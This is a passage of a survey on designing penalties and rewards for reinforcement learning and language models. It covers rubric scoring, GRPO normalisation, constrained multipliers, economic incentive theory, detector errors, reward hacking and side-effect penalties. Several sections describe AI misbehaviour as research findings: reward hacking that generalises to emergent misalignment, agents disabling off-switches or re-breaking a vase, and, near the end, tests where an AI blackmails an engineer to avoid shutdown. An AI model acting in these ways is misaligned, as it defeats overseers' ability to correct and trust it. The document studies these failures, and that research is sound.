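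Grouping criteria could not discourage faults that no criterion mentioned, such as recommending a needless high-risk test, so the rewritten groups included failure clauses, which are conditions that make the whole group fail. With these clauses, adding a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. Removing them reduced appropriateness modestly, from 36.8 to 34.5.

These results don't show that strict penalties are better than mild ones. A version with partial credit for each rewritten group scored 36.3 for appropriateness, almost the same as the all-or-nothing version. Treating the whole list as one all-or-nothing group gave 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5, and in about two thirds of training groups every answer received the same reward. None of the better methods scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

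Missing criteria were also part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found a similar conflict between rubric scores and overall quality, and attributed this to rubrics that left out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this explanation by adding one criterion to every list, with between a sixth and a third of the new total weight, that required answers to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with the rewritten groups, with no loss of coverage. Adding this one heavy criterion therefore helped the weighted sum about as much as regrouping the whole list, although the criterion closely resembled what the physicians' criteria measure.

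None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its original level. Adding a KL term with β = 0.01 helped the rewritten groups much more than it helped the sum. The rewritten groups reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the sum. Supervised training on example answers, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched the rewritten groups on HealthBench, but lowered the score on a medical exam by 5.7 points.

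The effect of the weighted sum also varied by subject. On a more general measure of appropriateness, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Grouping the original criteria helped little in science, where most criteria require an actual derivation, not just a mention of the right term.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) suggests a compromise between scoring criteria separately and scoring them in groups. Each criterion keeps its own score, but that score is adjusted for the other criteria it depends on. For instance, an answer that recommends the wrong drug should earn little for giving the correct dose of that drug.

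### Equal weights with unequal effects

Criteria with equal weights in a weighted sum can have unequal influence because judges often give continuous scores, such as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and are more confident about some criteria than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as its average score among answers that meet it minus its average among answers that don't. A criterion's influence is its weight times its gain. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so some criteria counted far more than others with the same weight.

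When Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to give every criterion the same gain, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. A small gain often means that the judge can barely tell good answers from bad ones, and dividing by it magnifies the judge's errors. They got better rankings by limiting how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two answers.

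Group-relative training changes the criteria's weights again. GRPO normally adds up the rewards and then divides by the standard deviation of the total. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that this can give very different answers the same advantage. Their method normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then rescales the sums over the whole training batch.

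Four answers to a hard maths problem, A to D, can each earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for being short. Only A is correct, and only B and C are short.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage if the total is normalised | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
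| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Normalising the total reward reinforces the correct answer, A, and the two short, wrong answers, B and C, equally. When each reward is normalised first, A gets an advantage of +1.73 for being correct, which is rare, and −1 for being long, for a sum of +0.73. B and C each get −0.58 for being wrong and +1 for being short, for a sum of +0.42. GDPO's last step, rescaling over the batch, doesn't change this order.

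The new method gives more weight to whatever is rare, which isn't always what the designer wants. Suppose A is correct and short, B is correct but long, and C and D are wrong but short. Normalising the total gives B, C and D the same advantage, −0.58. Normalising each reward first gives B −0.73 and the two wrong answers −0.42, because B is the only long answer. The designer would need a larger weight on correctness to rank B above the wrong answers.

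Differences in scale cause a further problem when GRPO normalises the total reward. If one reward has a standard deviation of 2 within the group and another, unrelated reward has 0.2, the first has ten times as much influence on the advantages, regardless of which matters more. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that normalising each reward first prevents training from ignoring the less variable one. As with the separately normalised penalties in *RLVP*, the designer has to choose the rewards' relative weights after normalising.

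Each added criterion still weakens the others. If n equally weighted rewards are independent, the sum of their normalised advantages has a standard deviation of √n, so rescaling the sum divides every advantage by about √n. With one task reward and nine others, the task's contribution falls to about 32% of what it would be alone.

### What separate normalisation achieved

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool use, where a model has to call the right software function in the right format. Averaged over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

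They then trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Before this training, DeepSeek-R1-7B got 55.4% of answers right on AIME, a difficult maths competition, but 85.6% of its answers exceeded the limit. Training with GRPO cut that share to 2.1% but lowered accuracy to 50.2%. GDPO did better on both measures, with 0.2% of answers over the limit and 53.1% accuracy.

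Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. Overlong answers became clearly more common only at a weight of 0.25. Liu and colleagues explain that when one objective is much easier than another, the model tends to maximise the easy one first, almost regardless of the weights.

Giving the length reward only to short answers that were also correct worked better. A wrong answer then earned neither reward. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7%, above the original model's, and 12.3% of answers were too long. With GRPO, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% of answers were too long. Changing the weight also had a steadier effect under this rule.

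In a programming experiment, researchers added a reward for code that ran without errors to two existing rewards, one for passing tests and one for writing short, correct solutions. With GDPO, the added reward reduced the share of programs with errors by 4 to 11 percentage points across four sets of problems, but the average share of tests passed fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points. With GRPO, errors also fell, and the share of tests passed rose on three of the four sets. A smaller contribution from the main task could explain the drop in tests passed with GDPO, but the experiment didn't isolate this cause.

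### Training with several limits

When each cost has its own limit, the multipliers on the costs change during training. If GRPO adds up the reward and penalties before normalising, raising one multiplier weakens every other term. Suppose a reward and two costs are independent, with equal standard deviations and multipliers of 1. After normalising, each term has a standard deviation of 0.58. If training raises the first cost's multiplier to 4, that cost's standard deviation grows to 0.94, while those of the reward and the other cost fall to 0.24. The model may then exceed the second cost's limit, which it had been meeting. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) normalises each term before applying the multipliers, which made the multipliers more stable in its experiments.

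Multipliers can also oscillate, as the delivery robot's did when it had only two routes. The final policy, which is the one developers usually deploy, may then be unbalanced even when the average over training is close to right.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, address this for any number of objectives. Soft objectives enter a weighted sum, while hard ones must each reach a minimum average score. Their method predicts the next change in the policy and multipliers and uses the prediction to correct the current update. For a multiplier, the correction replaces the latest violation gₜ with

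2gₜ − gₜ₋₁

so the multiplier rises more slowly when a violation is already shrinking. In the earlier example, the violations were 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the step size was 0.5. Starting from no previous violation, the corrected steps give multipliers of 3, 3.5, 3.5 and 3. These are exactly the values that the PID rule gave with its first two settings at 0.5, because adding up the corrected violations produces the same two terms. In their language-model experiment, the researchers applied the correction to the multiplier's logarithm, which keeps the multiplier positive but makes the match inexact.

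Li and colleagues prove that the policy and all the multipliers converge to the best solution, with an upper bound on the remaining error that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof requires that some policy can meet every hard objective by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every possible answer some probability. For a neural network with imperfect updates, they prove only that training gets close to the best solution, at a distance that depends on the errors in the updates. The step size they suggest is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hard objectives, so steps with nine objectives are a third as large as with one.

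In a toy problem with two possible answers, a constraint limited the more helpful answer to at most 30% of responses. The standard method kept oscillating around the solution, while the new one settled on it. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, choosing large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The new method met the safety limit with a competitive reward. The standard method ended with worse safety and scored lower on both measures in later tests, although those scores came from the same reward and cost models used in training. The experiment had only one reward and one cost, so it didn't test whether the new method keeps several multipliers stable at once.

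## Do penalties change behaviour that nobody penalised?

Every penalty so far has been for a behaviour that the designer thought to list. A penalty on a listed behaviour can also make unlisted ones more or less common. For a language model trained with a KL term, the reweighting formula gives the direction. As the coefficient on a cost c rises, the frequency of an unpenalised behaviour u changes at the rate

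−Cov(u, c) / β

where Cov is the covariance among responses to the same prompt. A penalty on one fault therefore also reduces faults that tend to accompany it, but it increases any that tend to take its place.

Suppose a chatbot gets a question it can't answer. It makes up an answer 50% of the time, gives an evasive reply 30% of the time, and admits that it doesn't know the other 20% of the time. The designer has a total penalty coefficient of 5β.

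| Penalties | Makes up an answer | Evades | Admits ignorance | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| 5β on made-up answers | 0.7% | 59.6% | 39.7% | 0.65 |
| 2.5β on each fault | 15.4% | 9.3% | 75.3% | 0.71 |

The concentrated penalty almost eliminates made-up answers but doubles the rate of evasion, so 60% of replies are still bad. Spreading the penalty changes the policy about as much but leaves only 25% of replies bad. The concentrated design is better only if a made-up answer is more than about 3.4 times as bad as an evasive one.

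### Effort that moves to whatever is measured

Economists studied this problem long before AI researchers did. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

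In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. Effort has a personal cost that rises more and more steeply, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to each measured result. Suppose the employer can measure the first of two tasks exactly and the second not at all. If the worker does some of both, the best bonus is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from one more unit of effort on each task. C₁₂/C₂₂, which is derived from the worker's cost of effort, is how much effort on the second task falls for each unit added to the first. If both tasks are worth 1 per unit and the worker drops 0.6 units of the second for each extra unit of the first, the best bonus for the first task is 0.4. If effort on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the best bonus is larger than B₁.

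Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, in an extreme case, a homeowner should pay a builder a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. In this case, punctuality is measurable but care is not, and a job done without any care is worthless. Both kinds of effort are equally tiring, so any bonus for punctuality draws all of the builder's effort away from care.

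*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this work to the design of AI rewards, but not every assumption carries over to penalties. An AI agent doesn't get tired, although a limit on steps or tokens can force a similar choice between tasks. The builder also does a useful amount of work for a fixed wage, whereas a robot that learns from scratch has no useful habits to lose. A language model does have such habits, because it can already write clearly and politely before reinforcement learning starts. The medical model whose answers became longer and less appropriate under a weighted checklist may have lost some of them.

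### Leaving something out of the reward

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a robot keeps optimising a reward that omits something people value. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. The robot's reward rises with some of these attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

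If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

The total loss can be unlimited under two further conditions. First, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for any chosen standard, a large enough change to the world must either be physically impossible or leave the world worse than that standard. The second condition holds if each attribute has diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are met.

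Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the amounts start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a total value of 18, and none can fall below zero. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement ends with 7.1 of each and none of the other two. This raises its reward from 6 to 14.1 but lowers the total value to 14.1.

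Even rough weights on the two missing attributes help a lot in this example. The final value is 15.5 with a weight of 0.1 on each, and 19.0 with a weight of 0.5. The maximum is 20, which requires equal weights. A designer who is unsure of the right weights therefore does better to include these two attributes at half their proper weight than to leave them out.

Penalties fit this model if each one counts as a reward for avoiding a fault. The theorem applies whether the reward omits one attribute or a hundred, so adding penalties to a list that remains incomplete does not remove the danger. But the theorem assumes that more of a rewarded attribute always earns more reward. With a penalty, there is no more reward to gain once the fault is gone, and a KL term stops the policy from moving indefinitely. Either can prevent the unlimited loss.

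If the reward can include only a few attributes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend choosing those that people currently value most relative to the resources each attribute uses, and revising the choice regularly as the situation changes. They prove that this improves outcomes if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world only slightly between revisions.

### When the detectors make mistakes

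More penalties need more detectors, and every detector makes mistakes. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. With one penalty of 1 point, a harmless answer has a 5% chance of losing the whole point. With ten penalties of 0.1 and independent errors, it has a 40% chance of losing something, but it rarely loses more than 0.2 points. The average loss is 0.05 points in both designs. If all ten detectors wrongly flag the same answers because they react to the same misleading word, a harmless answer again has a 5% chance of losing the whole point.

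If the designer holds the sum of the coefficients fixed, independent errors partly average out, by the same variance rule that determines how far small penalties move the policy. If the designer adds ten penalties at full strength, the typical total error is about 3.2 times as large as with one penalty when the errors are independent, and ten times as large when they are shared.

What matters for training is how large the errors are compared with real differences in behaviour. With small penalties, a KL term and errors unrelated to the behaviour itself, the reweighting formula gives the share of the measured improvement that is real:

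variance of the true penalty / (variance of the true penalty + variance of the errors)

The table assumes coefficients that add up to 1, independent behaviours with a variance of 4 each, and detector errors with a variance of 1.

| Design | Variance of the true penalty | Variance of the errors | Real share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behaviour, one detector | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Ten behaviours, independent errors | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |
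| Ten behaviours, the same error in every detector | 0.4 | 1 | 29% |
| One behaviour, ten detectors with independent errors | 4 | 0.1 | 98% |

Spreading penalties over ten behaviours doesn't make the total more reliable, because it shrinks the real differences as much as the errors. When the errors are shared, it makes the total much less reliable. Using one language model to judge every criterion makes shared errors more likely, and even the small judge in Li and Shi's experiments, which had only a few rules to check, raised some false alarms. The most reliable design in the table uses several independent detectors for a single behaviour.

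Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that noisier measures should carry weaker incentives. When tasks and errors are independent, the best bonus is B/(1 + kσ²), where σ² is the variance of the measurement error and k depends on the worker's risk aversion and the cost of effort. If B and k are both 1, the best bonus is 0.5 when the error variance is 1 and 0.2 when it is 4. Reinforcement learning agents usually aren't risk-averse, but noisy penalties still slow their training, so it is reasonable to put smaller coefficients on less reliable detectors for them too.

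### Why a KL term may not stop extreme errors

Averaging works badly when errors are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a reward equal to a response's true value plus an error, and examines whether a KL term keeps the policy from exploiting the error. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

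With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can collect a very high reward while hardly diverging from the reference policy. Suppose responses with an error of about t points have probability 1/t² under the reference policy. A policy that raises this probability to 10/t gains about 10 points on average. When t is 1,000, this policy gives such responses 1% of the time and diverges by about 0.08 nats. When t is a million, it gives them once in 100,000 responses and diverges by only 0.00015 nats, for the same gain. The true value of its responses hardly changes, because almost all of them are the same as before.

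If the probability instead falls as e⁻ᵗ, the same strategy with t = 1,000 requires a divergence of almost 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL term works when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The true value of the best policy's responses then grows without limit as β shrinks, as long as true value has no upper bound.

In tests, two open reward models gave scores that looked mostly light-tailed. The tests also included a search for inputs that the larger model scored far too highly. Using the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 points to the average reward and required 13 nats of divergence. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and real errors are probably not independent of quality. The theorem for heavy tails shows only that bad policies with high rewards exist, not that training will find them.

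If a cost can't fall below zero, the most a policy can gain from a missed violation is the penalty it should have incurred. But if a cost model can give extremely negative scores, one response scored far too low could outweigh everything else. Splitting the coefficient across many penalties helps little, because an error of a million points still contributes 100,000 when its coefficient is 0.1. Bounded costs prevent this, although a reward model with heavy-tailed errors could still cause the same problem.

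### Penalising the loss of options

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem of omitted attributes disappears if the robot keeps those attributes constant, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has listed them. One approach, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so the penalty can discourage the breakage even if nobody thought of vases.

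Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the return it could earn on that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing. Dividing by the second sum keeps the scale of the penalty about the same however many goals there are. Increases in ability count as well as decreases, because an agent that resists being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost.

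The researchers tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck for good. The agent used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough to stop it from trapping the crate. A version that planned several steps ahead avoided the side effects in all five worlds, while one without planning failed in the world where the agent could disable its off-switch.

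Reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty for finishing was exactly λ, the penalty coefficient. The reward for finishing was 1, so agents with λ above 1 never finished.

Other versions of the penalty caused new side effects. In one environment, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. When the penalty compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment prevented this.

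### A penalty on every change

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a larger test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns lie in the way, and disturbing them does not affect the reward. The test measures safety by how much the agent disturbs these green patterns.

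Wainwright and Eckersley tried the broadest possible penalty, which subtracts λ for every cell that differs from its starting state, apart from the agent and its goals. The table shows the results for removing patterns. Disturbance is on a scale where 1 is the most the agent could cause. In the random levels, spawners keep producing new yellow cells, and the yellow patterns score about 0.1 even if the agent leaves them alone.

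| λ | Task completed, static levels | Green disturbance, static levels | Task completed, random levels | Green disturbance, random levels | Yellow disturbance, random levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.27 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.21 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 70% | 0.19 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 49% | 0.12 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In the static levels, the penalty reduced side effects but also moderately reduced performance. In the random levels, a penalty of 0.5 slightly reduced the damage to green patterns but made the agent disturb the yellow ones ten times as much. New yellow cells counted as changes from the starting state, so the agent destroyed them to avoid the penalty. When the penalty was raised to 1.5, the agent did almost nothing.

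Navigation was even more sensitive. Without a penalty, agents reached the exit in 64% of attempts. A penalty of only 0.1 reduced this to 6.7%, and green disturbance stayed about the same, at 0.65 compared with 0.62.

In a later series of tests, Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* found that the exact penalty coefficient made little difference below about 0.35 in random levels where the agent removes patterns. As the coefficient rose above that, performance collapsed before side effects fell, so no value gave both good performance and safety. On a measure that weighted side effects heavily, every agent given the task of creating patterns scored worse than one that did nothing.

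### One random goal was enough

AUP did better in SafeLife, with only one auxiliary goal. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) first had the agent explore at random and trained a network to compress each view of the game into one number. The auxiliary goal, to make that number as high as possible, had no obvious connection to green patterns.

In the random levels where the agent builds patterns, AUP earned 111% of the reward of ordinary training and caused 39% of the side effects. An agent penalised for every changed cell usually earned nothing in these levels. In the easiest static levels, AUP caused 28% of the side effects of ordinary training. When the task was to remove patterns, AUP prevented only a quarter of the side effects, fewer than the penalty on every changed cell did.

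One advantage of AUP is that temporary changes incur small penalties. If the agent can move between two states in at most k steps each way, the difference in what it can achieve on any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 is at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

These experiments use a discount factor of 0.97, so the limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to reverse, 8.8 for one that takes ten steps, and 33 for a permanent change. Counting changed cells gives all three changes the same value.

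Turner and colleagues suggest that one goal was enough because an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including one chosen at random. If so, a single penalty can protect many things that nobody listed.

The researchers also tried two, four and eight auxiliary goals, dividing the coefficient by the number of goals. This is close to the missing experiment, because the total coefficient stays fixed while the number of penalties changes. More than two goals worked poorly, which surprised them, since extra goals had reduced side effects in the small grid worlds without hurting task performance.

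However, this result is little evidence about spreading penalties over different behaviours, because all the goals in this test came from the same number and the extra ones added almost no variety. Each goal did have its own network to estimate what the agent could achieve, and each network made its own errors. Averaging can't fully cancel these errors, because the penalty counts both mistaken increases and mistaken decreases as changes.

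The coefficient still needed tuning, because the agent became more cautious as the final coefficient rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and stopped moving at larger values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises the original method for giving designers no principled way to choose the coefficient and no guarantee about the rate of violations. Its own method adjusts the coefficient during use and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

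### What language models learn from narrow training

Language models can generalise from training, so correcting one behaviour might improve others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can achieve its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They mostly trained models on example responses rather than with penalties, but report similar effects when they used the same kinds of prompts in reinforcement learning.

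Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas very similar to the test, with responses that never took the unethical option, reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits covering a wider range of situations.

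Examples that looked much less like the test worked better. In these examples, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model answers thoughtfully. About 3 million tokens of them produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model trained on them did best on the wider audit. The quality of the answers mattered most. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles.

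Adding descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary harmlessness training also made misbehaviour on the test fall faster, even though the model never needed the tools. This is evidence for discouraging a behaviour in a wider range of situations, which is different from adding more kinds of penalty.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of narrow training. It was trained on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods, in situations unlike its training. Penalising a visible sign of bad behaviour can suppress the sign without changing the behaviour.

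Bad behaviour can generalise too. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that learning to exploit flawed rewards in realistic training can lead to broader misbehaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this effect, so it appears only in certain contexts. A low rate of bad behaviour on the usual tests is therefore weak evidence that a remedy has worked.

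How a correction generalises also depends on what the model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different written descriptions of how they should behave, then gave them identical examples of good behaviour. The models could learn different values from these examples, depending on which description they had read about. The same penalty might likewise have different side effects in two models, even if both stop the penalised behaviour.
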